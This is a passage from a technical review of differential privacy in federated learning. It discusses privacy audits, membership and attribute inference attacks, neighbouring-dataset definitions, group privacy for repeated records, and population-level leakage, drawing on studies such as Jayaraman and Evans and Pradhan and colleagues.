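Andrew and colleagues ran both federated methods on the same task, with a stated ε of 34.5. Their own method gave 6.8, and the method of Maddock and colleagues gave 0.88. An ordinary count of errors showed that ε was at least 1.82, so 0.88 was too low for an attacker who can send any update, though Maddock and colleagues had a weaker attacker in mind.

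A single run can also produce a strict limit. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) tossed a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, trained once, and guessed each result, skipping the doubtful ones. They proved that, with negligible δ, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than if the guesses were independent and each was right as often as the classic limit allows. In non-federated training on small photographs, they showed an ε of at least 1.8, where the privacy proof for the training gave at most 4.

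Some of the remaining gap comes from the auditing method. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), audits with many runs can approach the true ε if the auditor picks the right datasets, while single-run audits of some algorithms seem to stay below it however much data they use. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gains precision by using the canaries' actual scores instead of reducing each to a yes or no. It reports that this clearly outperforms the federated method of Andrew and colleagues.

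The attackers in these federated audits see noisy sums or the final model. They try to detect whether a client took part, which the server's operator already knows. None of the audits tests a server that reads Ines's own update before anyone adds noise.

### The NIST genomics challenge

In 2025 the US standards agency NIST gave outside researchers a set of federated models to attack. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that ranked first against the models with no noise and with weak noise.

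Each record listed 125,767 gene variants from a soybean genome, and the models predicted which of four colours the seed coat would have. Four clients each trained on their own share of the records for 100 passes. One set of models had no noise. For the other two sets, the clients added noise during their own training, with ε = 200 for one set, ε = 10 for the other, and δ = 0.00001 for both. The attacker was the server, which could submit records to each client's model and see the probabilities it gave for the four colours. One client colluded with the server by revealing which records were its own. The server then had to assign each of 73 complete records to the client that had trained on it, or to none.

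De Carvalho Bertoli's attack had two stages. He first trained seven standard classifiers to separate records that might be in a client's data from records that certainly weren't. The labels were poor, because 10 of the 23 "possible" records for the colluding client were not members. He then trained another classifier on the colluding client's true membership labels to combine the seven scores with the model's error on each record, and adjusted it to each of the other clients using their known non-members.

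| Noise | Correct assignments, 73 records | Best rival attack | Members found, at most 1% false alarms | Members found, at most 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 30% | 6 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ε = 200 | 38% | 29% | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| ε = 10 | 25% | 27% | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time, so at ε = 10 nobody did better than chance. At ε = 200, the lead over the best rival was not statistically significant. The last two columns come from a separate test on the colluding client's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, a simpler attack that used only the model's error found 12 of the 13 members without noise and none at ε = 200. An auditor who ran only that attack would have concluded that ε = 200 was enough.

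These numbers are too small to estimate the real ε well. In the audit calculation above, finding four members with at most one false alarm would support a lower limit on ε of less than 1, compared with the stated 200. Finding none of 13 members at ε = 10 is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 20%. The models with and without noise also differed in their optimiser and in how they normalised the data between layers.

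The 100 passes encouraged the models to memorise, which helped the attacker. In a separate simulation of 50 federated rounds with up to 20 passes in each, de Carvalho Bertoli found that the shared model predicted the colour correctly about 93% of the time without noise and 80% to 85% of the time at ε = 200. At ε = 10, the noise stopped the attack but also cut the model's accuracy to between 16% and 47%, too low to be useful.

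The study measures membership inference, not attribute inference. The attacker started with complete records, including gene variants and seed colour, and inferred only whose training data each record belonged to. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on whether an attacker could infer an unknown variant.

### Different risks at the same budget

Two models with the same stated ε can leak different amounts of information to an attacker. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took language models pretrained on a large public text collection and fine-tuned them on other texts with differential privacy. The training was centralized rather than federated. They reported how often an attacker would rank a random member of the training data above a random non-member, which is 50% for guessing.

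At ε = 8, the strongest attack averaged 78% on books, code and emails of the kind the models were first trained on, and 73% on less familiar chat dialogues and German encyclopedia articles. Whether the models had already seen the same texts or only similar ones made little difference. The training method mattered more. On the less familiar texts, the figure was 64% when engineers trained a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and 87% when they retrained only the model's last layer.

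Marek and colleagues conclude that sensitive data call for a very small budget, even below 0.1, but their own figures don't fit that advice well. At ε = 0.1 with a tiny δ, a valid guarantee limits this measure to about 52.5%, yet the strongest attack averaged 64% on the familiar texts. For models retrained in full, the average fell only from 80% to 75% as ε dropped from 8 to 0.1. Something other than the privacy budget must have contributed, such as a difference between the members and non-members, a choice of attack settings that favoured high scores, or an error in the guarantee.

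Their results with a weaker attack, which compares the adapted model with the public original, don't have this problem. At ε = 8, this attack averaged 55% on the familiar texts and 51% on the unfamiliar ones, and at ε = 0.1 it was close to chance on both. This supports the finding that similar data are more exposed, but the effect is much smaller.

### Does low measured leakage justify a large ε?

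Some researchers take such gaps as a reason to accept privacy budgets that provide almost no formal guarantee. As Nasr and colleagues describe the argument, the proof assumes a stronger attacker than any real one, so actual privacy is probably much better, and less noise makes a better model. They cite earlier work suggesting that language models might be safe in practice even at ε = 100,000. Maddock and colleagues also call differential privacy conservative and propose measuring leakage to complement the theoretical bound.

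Others argue that a guarantee has to cover attacks nobody has invented yet. Jayaraman and Evans write that "attacks only get better", and Jagielski and colleagues call it hopeless to try to anticipate all of them. Past audits support this view, since researchers repeatedly raised the measured ε without changing the noise. The genomics result at ε = 200 is a small example of this.

Accepting a large ε based on an audit is reasonable only if the tested attack is close to the best possible one and future attackers will have no more access than the auditor assumed. In the forum experiment with a stated ε of 300, the estimated ε was about 2 for an attacker who saw only the final model but 382 for one who saw every round. The lower estimate would therefore no longer apply if the intermediate models leaked. The canaries must also be at least as exposed as the most exposed real client, and the audit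 must test the inference of concern. This last condition fails most often for attribute inference, because a membership audit of the final model provides very little evidence about whether a server can infer from a single update that a speaker is a woman. Testing attribute-inference attacks on noisy updates provides better evidence.

Andrew and colleagues suggest building confidence in the measure by publishing it and inviting others to design an attack that succeeds where it predicts little leakage. They compare this with the hash function SHA-3, which people trust without a proof because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can replace a broken hash function, but they can't recall a model that others have already copied. Facts such as a person's ethnicity also stay sensitive for life.

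Insisting on a proven limit on leakage is worth the lost accuracy only if the attacker assumed in the proof could plausibly appear and the limit is low enough to rule something out. At ε = 200, the limit is too high to do so. An engineer who relies on it is in practice relying on the failure of known attacks, just like people who openly accept large privacy budgets.

Audits are more reliable when engineers use them to compare designs. Andrew and colleagues held the noise fixed and let each canary take part once, twice, four times or eight times. The estimated ε rose steeply as participation increased. Limiting how often a phone may take part therefore reduced what their attack could find, without adding noise.

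## Which change to the data the budget covers

An attacker who wants to know Ines's sex often already knows that she took part, because the server chose her phone. Most software for private training calculates ε for a different attacker, who knows her exact data and wants to find out whether the training used them.

Suppose for now that Ines contributes a single recording. The membership attacker has to distinguish the full dataset from the same dataset without her recording. These two datasets are neighbours under the add/remove definition. The attribute attacker has to distinguish two datasets that both contain a recording from Ines, with a woman's voice in one and a man's in the other. These are neighbours under the substitution definition, where one record replaces another. The same noise has a different ε under each definition.

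Published work uses both add/remove and substitution, sometimes for the same algorithm. One example is DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training with clipping and noise. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), research on random sampling and later privacy accounting for DP-SGD both use add/remove, while the original analysis of DP-SGD with trade-off curves uses substitution. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) write in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* that DP-SGD guarantees privacy under substitution. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) call add/remove the standard approach in *Beyond Membership*, though both papers cite the same 2016 paper for DP-SGD. A reader who finds only "ε = 4" in a paper can't tell which change it covers.

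Pillutla and colleagues say add/remove is popular because it matches a choice people have, to keep their data out of the training, and because it suits the analysis of training on random samples. Its drawback is that neighbouring datasets differ in size, so the number of records must also be kept secret. Some engineers avoid this with a "zero-out" definition, which replaces Ines's record with a blank that contributes nothing. A zero-out budget is comparable to an add/remove budget, and neither covers the replacement of one real record with another at the stated ε.

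### Why a swap can move the sum twice as far

Let u be the clipped contribution of the woman's recording and v that of the man's. Neither is longer than C, so removing one of them moves the sum by at most C. Replacing u with v moves it by

‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖ ≤ 2C.

The change from a swap reaches 2C when both contributions have length C and point in opposite directions. Pillutla and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which removing a contribution takes it from 1 to 0, while replacing it can take it from 1 to −1.

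Two contributions of the maximum length C, at an angle θ to each other, are 2C · sin(θ/2) apart. That distance is C at 60 degrees, about 1.4C at 90 and 2C at 180. If the two versions of Ines's recording produce such contributions less than 60 degrees apart, swapping one for the other changes the sum less than removing either would. But clipping limits only the length of a contribution, so engineers who want a guarantee have to allow for 180 degrees.

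Now take one release of the sum with a noise multiplier σ of 1, and set δ to 0.00001.

| What the attacker tries to tell apart | Largest shift | μ | ε | Best accuracy with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's record is present or absent | C | 1 | about 4.4 | 69% |
| Her record has one of two opposed values | 2C | 2 | about 10 | 84% |

The gap is wider for an attacker who answers only when confident. With one false alarm per 1,000 people, the best membership attacker detects 1.8% of participants, while an attacker who wrongly labels one man in 1,000 as a woman can identify 14% of the women.

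The second row is consistent with the guarantee. The 69% in the first row is correct, but it limits a different attack from guessing Ines's sex. For this noise, the general bound on attribute-inference success from Kulynych and colleagues is 84% even when the curve covers only add/remove changes. The bound allows for two versions of her data that lie on opposite sides of a dataset without her.

For attributes with many values, the add/remove curve can give the lower limit. If the attacker has to pick Ines's home town from a hundred equally likely ones, the general bound on the chance of a correct guess is 9% with the add/remove separation of 1 and 37% with the substitution separation of 2. Both limits are valid, so the engineer can use the lower one. Pradhan and colleagues are right that an add/remove ε overstates protection against attribute inference if somebody reads it as a substitution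 ε, but an add/remove guarantee still limits attribute inference when the calculation is right.

Engineers who have only an add/remove budget can convert it to a substitution budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes a substitution as one removal plus one addition, so the usual rule doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. In the example, ε becomes about 8.8 and δ becomes about 0.0008, which is 80 times its original value. Keeping δ at 0.00001 requires an ε of about 10, more than double the original. Pradhan and colleagues found the same pattern in DP-SGD, especially when each training step uses much of the data and adds little noise. They recommend calculating the substitution budget directly from the algorithm because the general rule is looser than necessary.

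### Planted examples that exceeded the add/remove budget

Pradhan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether this difference shows up in trained models. In their audits, which otherwise followed the usual procedure, they trained half the models on one version of a record and half on another, rather than half with a canary and half without it. The attacker knew both versions and had to work out which one a model's training data contained.

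The first test was an artificial worst case. Only the target record contributed to the training. Its contribution always had the full clipping length, and the contributions from its two versions pointed in opposite directions. Training ran for 500 steps, and the attacker saw only the accumulated noisy result. Over three repeats of 25,000 runs each, the measured ε exceeded the add/remove ε and came close to the substitution ε.

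The other audits used real datasets and an attacker who saw only the current version of the model. In the strongest of them, the auditors planted an update directly. They put the whole clipping length into the parameter that changes least during ordinary training, with a plus sign in half the models and a minus sign in the other half. The attacker then checked which way that parameter had moved.

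A weaker attacker could only plant a training record. Pradhan and colleagues picked a target that an ordinary model predicted with low confidence and tried three replacements for it: an invented input optimised to push the model in the opposite direction from the target, the same input with a wrong label, and a real record from outside the training data whose effect was most opposed to the target's. The attacker compared the model's outputs for the target and its replacement.

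| Training | Planted update | Planted record |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, last layer retrained on 500 photographs | Above the add/remove ε | Above the add/remove ε at high sampling rates |
| Text classifier, one layer trained on 5,000 film-review sentences | Above the add/remove ε and close to the substitution ε | Could exceed the add/remove ε but stayed well short of the substitution ε |
| Shopping classifier, trained from scratch on 50,000 purchase records | Above the add/remove ε and close to the substitution ε | Not above the add/remove ε |

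Each repeat of these audits took 2,500 trained models, half with each version. If the false-alarm rate is at most α and the miss rate at most β, the auditors calculate

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

and convert μ into ε. The formula assumes that the trade-off curve has the Gaussian shape, which training on random samples matches only approximately. In return, it can show much larger values. With 1,250 models on each side, an ordinary count of errors couldn't demonstrate an ε above about 5.8.

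The attacks often fell short, mostly because of the sampling rate, which is the probability that a training step uses a given record. Pradhan and colleagues tried rates of 100%, 25% and 6.25% on the photographs. At low rates, training rarely uses the planted record, and all the attacks weakened, especially those with planted records. The planted-record attacks also weakened late in training, and their strength depended on the clipping length, the learning rate and the number of steps. In the shopping model, random starting parameters and a different optimiser weakened them further. At the lowest rates, the estimates were still rising after 2,500 models, so part of the shortfall came from too few runs.

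None of the experiments tried to infer a trait such as sex or accent. The wrong-label test comes closest, since the two versions of the record differ in only one field. But the auditors chose a target that was difficult for the model and the label that pushed training hardest in the opposite direction, and they told the attacker both candidates. The experiments show that an add/remove ε is not a valid limit for this kind of attack, and that leakage can exceed it in models trained on real data. They don't measure how much a typical person's attribute leaks.

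All the training was centralised, but Pradhan and colleagues say that the planted-update method can also audit federated models. This is plausible because clients send updates directly. Such an audit would test the stated guarantee against a client that can send any update, rather than measure the leakage from an ordinary phone.

### Twenty recordings of the same voice

Suppose now that 20 of Ines's recordings are used in training instead of one, and that the privacy unit is a single recording. The noise gives a separation of μ = 0.1 for replacing one of them, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.34 at δ = 0.00001. This is strong protection for one recording, since an attacker who tries to tell a woman's recording from a man's is right at most 52% of the time.

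Ines's sex, however, is audible in all 20 of her records. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that if the separation for one record is μ, the separation for k records is at most kμ. The separation for one of her records is 0.1, so for all 20 it is at most 2. The guarantee for her sex is therefore an ε of about 10, and the limit on the attacker's accuracy rises from 52% to 84%.

The full twentyfold weakening occurs only if all 20 replacements push the sum in the same direction. If they pushed in unrelated directions, their combined effect would be about 4.5 times that of one replacement (the square root of 20), and the best attacker would be right 59% of the time. A trait shared by all the recordings is likely to be closer to the first case, because each recording contains much the same difference in voice.

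Converting ε and δ without knowing the type of noise gives a much weaker guarantee. The general rule for k records multiplies ε by k and δ by k · e^((k−1)ε). For the same 20 recordings, ε becomes 6.8 and δ becomes 0.13, a δ far too large to be useful.

*ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) calculated how fast a realistic guarantee weakens when it has to cover more records. With a noise multiplier of 5 and 100,000 training steps, each using 1% of the records, ε was 2.85 for one record, 2,100 for 32 and 11,400 for 64. Much of this increase comes from the paper's conversion, which is based on Rényi differential privacy. If the training behaved like a single Gaussian release with the same initial ε, the theorem above would give an ε of about 330 for 32 records. That is still no protection in practice, so a tighter calculation wouldn't make the record-level guarantee adequate for 32 records.

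### Noise on one attribute at a time

The privacy unit can also be smaller than a record. Some data owners add noise to each field separately, with more noise on the sensitive fields. Label differential privacy, which Pradhan and colleagues describe as a special case of substitution, hides only a record's label. Noise on a protected field does little to hide its value if the other fields reveal it.

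*Exploiting attribute correlation for reconstruction attacks on differentially private multi-attributed data* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with car journeys in Beijing. Each record had a start point, end point, travel time, speed and direction. The end point was the sensitive attribute, but anyone who knows the other values can calculate roughly where the car stopped.

Under their theorem, the budgets add up. Suppose a data owner protects the end point with ε = 0.5 and five related fields with ε = 1 each. If the noise on the fields is independent, an attacker who infers the end point from those five faces a limit of ε = 5. Jiang and colleagues take the larger of 0.5 and 5 as the effective budget. This fits their attack, which ignores the noisy end point. An attacker who used everything in the release would be limited only by the total, ε = 5.5.

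In the experiments, the attacker trained neural networks on half of the original records to predict the sensitive value from the other values, then applied them to the noisy version of the remaining half. With ordinary numerical noise, the best network's estimates of where journeys ended were 47% closer to the true end points than the noisy values were. The improvement was 50% for a set of company accounts, in which the sensitive figure was the sum of several others. The attack was less effective against other kinds of protection. When the owner sorted values into ranges and randomly changed the range, the attack removed 39% of the error for the journeys. It removed only 19% for the accounts, because the ranges destroyed the exact sum.

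These percentages compare the attacker's estimate with the noisy value, so they don't show how much the attacker learned from the release. Heavy noise can move an end point so far that a guess at the middle of Beijing would be closer to the true location. A better baseline would be an attacker with the same training records but no access to the protected half.

The study concerns published data, not federated training, but its source for the attacker's knowledge is realistic, since another member of a federation often holds records in the same format. The correlations between fields defeat a guarantee that assumes one field can change while the others stay the same. A correct record-level guarantee still holds because it covers changes to all fields of a record at once.

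### What client-level protection repairs

If each client is one person's phone, engineers can solve the problem of repeated recordings by having the phone combine everything it has learned from Ines's recordings into one update before clipping that update to length C. Whether she has 20 recordings or 200, removing her moves the sum by at most C, and replacing her with a man moves it by at most 2C. With σ = 1, an attacker who sees one noisy sum is right about her sex at most 84% of the time. Correlated fields don't change these limits, because the whole update falls within one privacy unit.

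The guarantee must still account for how often each person takes part. Pillutla and colleagues point out that if someone's phone joins ten rounds and uses different recordings in each, every recording is used only once but the person's data is used ten times.

Institutions are harder to protect in this way because a hospital's update combines many patients. If Ines withdraws her record, the hospital remains in training but sends a different update. Her withdrawal therefore counts as a substitution in the client-level calculation, with a possible shift of up to 2C. Removing one patient among thousands usually changes the update far less, but clipping the hospital's whole update doesn't guarantee this.

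Each hospital can instead protect single records. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) studies this approach and assumes that nobody has more than one record anywhere in the federation. It leaves two common exceptions to future work: a student who enrols twice at the same school, and a customer with credit cards from several banks.

### When several clients hold one person's data

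Suppose three hospitals have records of Ines, and the client-level guarantee has a separation of 1 for adding or removing one hospital. Changing her data could change each hospital's update by up to 2C, so the worst-case separation is 6. An attacker could then guess correctly up to 99.9% of the time. Kato and colleagues conclude that client-level privacy does not meaningfully protect a person whose records are spread over several institutions.

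One proposal is to limit each person's influence across the whole federation. Each hospital calculates a separate contribution for each patient, clips it to a maximum size C, and multiplies it by a weight. Each patient's weights add up to 1 across all the hospitals. If Ines has records at three hospitals and the weights are equal, her contribution is at most C/3 at each, so removing her changes the sum by at most C, however many records she has.

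To do this, the hospitals have to know which records belong to the same person, and Kato and colleagues assume the hospitals have already matched these records under common identifiers. Weights that reflect how many records each hospital holds make the model more accurate but could reveal something about patients, so the scheme adds cryptography to hide that information from the server and the other hospitals. It also assumes that none of the participants collude.

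Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured what different privacy units achieve when each person's data are spread across several clients. They used images of handwritten characters from 3,500 people. Half of the writers took part, each with about 140 images spread over 16 clients, and half of those images were used in training. The attacker tried to find out whether a given writer had taken part by checking whether the model made unusually small errors on other samples of that person's handwriting.

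The noise had a stated budget of ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001 in every case. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the noise was meant to hide | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 82% | 92% |
| One image | 73% | 85% |
| One person | 65% | 82% |
| One client | 51% | 41% |

At the same ε, hiding a person reduced the attack's success more than hiding an image did, and lowered the model's accuracy by less than four additional points. Under either kind of noise, an attacker with the actual training images did about as well as one with other samples. The attack therefore seems to depend on a writer's style, which all of that person's images share, much as Ines's recordings share her voice. However, the attack inferred membership, and the study didn't test whether it could reveal an attribute of the writer.

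Suri and colleagues describe the client-level protection in the last row, where each client added its own noise, as strictly stronger than person-level protection. This is true for someone whose data are all held by one client. For a writer with images at all 16 clients, the formal limit could be as weak as ε = 64, because changing that writer's data would change 16 separately protected messages. The attack failed in this test, probably because the noise had destroyed most of what the model could learn, as the model's 41% accuracy suggests.

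A privacy budget that covers all of one person's data still doesn't cover the connections between different people's records. Humphries and colleagues tested membership attacks on training sets whose members shared a trait that non-members lacked, such as living in a particular health region. Attacks succeeded more often than when both groups came from the same population. When a clustering algorithm separated the two groups, some attacks identified every member correctly despite the noise. Humphries and colleagues stress that this "does not mean that DP is broken or flawed". Differential privacy limits the effect of one record while the others stay fixed, and in these tests the attacker could recognise a member from what the other records had in common.

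## Inferences from population patterns

An attacker who relies on what people have in common doesn't need the target's record to be in the training data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard example. A medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that Mary smokes raises her premiums. The insurer has learned something about Mary's health, but would have learned it even if she hadn't taken part in the study. Dwork attributes the harm to the finding rather than to Mary's participation. The finding may also help Mary by giving her a reason to stop smoking.

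Differential privacy permits inferences from population patterns by design. It compares a study's results with and without one person's data, and a study can show that smoking causes cancer whether or not it includes a particular smoker. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) accept that an insurer knows more about a smoker after such a study than before. They hold that the smoker's own information didn't leak, because the effect on the smoker is the same whether or not the smoker took part.

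A stricter definition might require that an attacker learn nothing about anyone from the results. Cryptographers require this of encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper can't read but the intended reader can, using a key. Everyone who reads a published study sees the same results, so if an insurer could learn nothing from them, a doctor couldn't either.

A model that recognises emotion in speech is useful only if it works for people outside its training data, so its parameters have to capture patterns that hold for them too. Anyone who can extract those patterns can also apply them to those people.

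*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) showed how well such patterns survive noise. Cormode counted how often each value of a sensitive attribute, such as occupation, occurred with each value of the other attributes in survey records of 30,718 adults and 10,108 internet users. He then added differential-privacy noise to the counts and used them to build a simple classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the others.

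For ε between 0.1 and 1, the noise changed the counts by a few people to a few dozen, which is enough to hide one person. But if 3,000 of the 4,000 people in an occupation are men, an error of 50 changes the estimated share of men by only about one percentage point. The classifier still had some predictive power at ε = 0.01, and it predicted occupation about as well for people Cormode had left out of the counts as for people in them. Of the predictions made with more than 80% confidence, up to 85% were right. These covered about 1% of the adults for occupation and about 25% for marital status.

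### Two ways to measure the attacker's gain

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined a measure of attribute inference that leaves population patterns out. It comes from the following experiment:

1. Draw a training set from the population and train a model on it.
2. Toss a coin to decide whether to pick a random record from the training set or draw a new one from the population.
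3. Remove the sensitive attribute from that record, give the attacker the rest along with access to the model, and ask for the missing value.

The attribute advantage is

Pr[correct | training record] − Pr[correct | new record].

An attacker who applies a pattern that holds for everyone is right equally often about people in the training data (members) and people outside it (non-members), so the attacker's advantage is zero. The advantage is positive only if the model reveals more about members than about non-members, for instance because it has memorised members' records. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker with this advantage can also distinguish members from non-members. Differential privacy limits membership inference, so it limits this advantage too.

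Under this measure, an attacker who suspects that a record is new can raise the advantage by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can do it has already worked out who was in the training data.

A different measure compares the attacker with somebody who has no model. Let a be the attacker's success rate on people in the training data, b the success rate of the same attack on people outside it, and c the success rate of an attacker who has the same background knowledge but no model. Then

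a − c = (a − b) + (b − c).

The total gain from having the model is a − c. The attribute advantage, a − b, measures individual leakage, which depends on a person's own data, and is the only part that differential privacy limits. The remainder, b − c, measures population leakage, which is what the model reveals about people in general.

Suppose an attacker wants to know which region Ines comes from and would guess correctly 30% of the time without a model. From a speech model, the attacker learns how people from different regions pronounce their vowels, and can then guess correctly for 80% of participants and 79% of everyone else. The attribute advantage, which is the difference between those two rates, is only one percentage point, but the model has raised the attacker's success on participants by 50 points.

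Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with someone who has no model, but set the idea aside because they attributed the attacker's gains over that person to "pre-existing patterns" in the population. Their version could not have detected population leakage anyway, because it assumes that the person without the model knows the statistics of the whole population and makes the best possible guess from them. No model can improve on that guess for someone outside the training data, so b − c can never be positive. Measuring population leakage requires a comparison with someone who has limited knowledge of the population.

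### Texas patients and US census respondents

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, varied this knowledge directly. They built one dataset from 925,128 patient records at 441 Texas hospitals and another from about 1.7 million US census records from 2019. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records drawn from each dataset, using centralised rather than federated training. The Texas model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year.

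The attackers knew everything about 10,000 people in the training data except one attribute. In the Texas data, they had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, and in the census data, the 100 people most likely to be Asian. Random picks would be right 28% of the time in the Texas data and 6% in the census data. The attackers also had the complete records of 5,000, 500 or 50 other people from the same population.

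Jayaraman and Evans compared three approaches:

- **Imputation.** The attacker has no access to the model and trains a separate neural network on the records they hold to predict the missing attribute.
- **Black-box attack.** The attacker can only query the model. They fill in "Hispanic" for a patient and check how confident the model then is in the procedure the patient really had.
- **White-box attack.** The attacker can see the values that the model's neurons calculate. They take the records they hold, fill in "Hispanic" for everyone, and find the ten neurons whose values best separate the people for whom this is true from the rest. They then use these ten neurons to score the candidates.

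An attacker can also combine a score from the model with imputation. The table shows the average number of correct picks out of 100.

| Attack | Texas, 5,000 records | Texas, 500 | Texas, 50 | Census, 5,000 records | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Black-box with imputation, no noise | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| White-box, no noise | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
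| White-box, ε = 1 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 88 | 85 | 76 |

The black-box attack alone did no better than random picks, and adding it to imputation made little difference in most cases. Earlier black-box attacks looked more successful because researchers had not compared them with imputation. When Jayaraman and Evans tested such attacks on the race of everyone in the census data, the best was right 83% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation and 78% for always guessing the most common race.

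The white-box attack was no more accurate than imputation when the attacker held 5,000 records, but it was far more accurate when the attacker held fewer. When the attacker held 500 census records and the model was trained at ε = 1, the attack was right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for imputation.

This 60-point gap overstates the model's contribution. Imputation was right 55% of the time with only 50 census records, so an attacker with 500 could have done better than 25% by using only 50 of them. The neural network used for imputation evidently worked badly with 500 records, of which only about 30 would have belonged to Asian people. Compared with 55%, the model added 30 points, which is still large. For Texas at ε = 1, the white-box attack was 9 points better than imputation with 500 records and 22 points better than imputation with 50.

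The census model predicted new people's incomes correctly 86% of the time with or without noise. The Texas model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30% with noise, so a hospital would probably not want to use it, yet an attacker could still infer patients' ethnicity from its neurons about as well as before. In the census model, the ten chosen neurons correlated more strongly with race after training with noise. Their average correlation was 0.38 with noise and 0.29 without it when the attacker held 5,000 records. Jayaraman and Evans suspect that the noise accidentally strengthened this relationship.

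People in the training data were hardly more exposed than anyone else. At ε = 1, with an attacker who held 5,000 records, the white-box attack was correct for 88% of the records it picked from the census training data and 89% of those it picked from other census records. The figures for Texas were 49% and 48%. However, one attack that combined the Texas model with imputation was correct for 62% of its picks from the training data and 55% of those from other records, so the model may also have leaked some information about individuals.

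Jayaraman and Evans contrast the one-point attribute advantage in Texas with the 22-point gain over imputation. The first figure comes from an attacker with 5,000 records and the second from an attacker with only 50. With 5,000 records, the white-box attack did worse than imputation. The contrast therefore holds only if an attacker with 50 records would also do about equally well on people inside and outside the training data. This is plausible, because the attack identifies neurons that respond to ethnicity in general.

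Another experiment supports that assumption. In the Texas model without noise, Jayaraman and Evans looked for Hispanic patients whom imputation rated as unlikely to be Hispanic but the white-box attack confidently identified. They found about 39 in each run and retrained the model without their records. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. The attack's overall precision barely changed. Removing 39 records from 50,000 leaves the relationship between ethnicity and the other attributes intact.

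### Why this doesn't break the guarantee

The census result seems to contradict the limits on attribute inference, because the white-box attack reached 85%. If δ is negligible, a budget of ε = 1 lets the odds of a correct guess grow by a factor of at most 2.7, so an attacker who starts at 25% should get no further than 48%. Doubling the budget, to allow for a guarantee that covers only adding or removing a record, would raise the limit to 71%.

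But those limits assume an attacker who already knows every record except the target's, which for the census model means 49,999 complete records. Such an attacker would start above 25%, since imputation with 5,000 records was already right 91% of the time, and the model did not improve on that.

The attacker with 500 records used the model as a substitute for the records they didn't have. Differential privacy limits how much more this attacker can learn because the target's record is in the training data, but not how much they can learn from the other 49,999 people. The attack had similar results for people inside and outside the training data, which suggests that including the target's record added close to nothing.

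*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 census, argues against comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release, because the comparison counts learning a general fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, as a privacy violation. That is a good reason not to use the comparison to test whether the noise works as promised, but someone deciding whether to release a model still needs it to see how much the release would help an attacker.

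Hiding a population pattern would take far more noise than hiding one record. The census training data included about 3,000 Asian people. At ε = 1, the separation is about 0.27 for one record, so the worst-case separation for all 3,000 together is about 800. Reducing that to 1 would take roughly 800 times as much noise, and the model would learn nothing useful.

### Population patterns in federated learning

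In ordinary federated learning, every client receives the model's parameters during training, so a client can carry out a white-box attack without stealing the model, as an outsider might have to. A client such as a hospital also holds complete records of its own patients, but these may be few or unrepresentative, which is when a model is most useful to an attacker.

In a similar test, Jayaraman and Evans gave attackers 5,000 records from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where only 19% of the records belonged to Hispanic people. Imputation was then right 44% of the time instead of 62%, while the white-box attack on the model trained at ε = 1 was right 51% of the time. Federated training might produce somewhat different neurons, but a federated model that predicts equally well has to capture much the same patterns, so it probably poses a similar risk.

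The noise that Ines's phone adds to her update can limit the attack on speech emotion models, because that attack applies a pattern learned from other people to the update. The noise does almost nothing against someone who applies a pattern from the finished model to a public video of her.

Secure aggregation doesn't remove population patterns either, because it is designed to deliver the combined result exactly. For example, *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) uses data on immune cells from 261 blood donors, 162 of whom had the autoimmune disease lupus. Its method lets hospitals find patterns of gene activity that span many types of immune cell without sharing the data on individual cells. Each hospital finds the main patterns among its own donors and sends a summary to a coordinator, who merges the summaries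 and releases the shared patterns. Each donor's scores, which measure how strongly the donor shows each pattern, stay at the hospital.

Faes and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sensitive attributes from donors' scores on the released patterns. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person with an attribute above a random person without it, was 0.81 for self-reported ancestry and 0.65 for sex, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Secure aggregation, which they simulated without running the cryptography, reduced the AUC of a membership attack from 0.91 to 0.61. It did nothing to prevent the inference of ancestry, because the classifier used the merged patterns that the hospitals wanted to produce.

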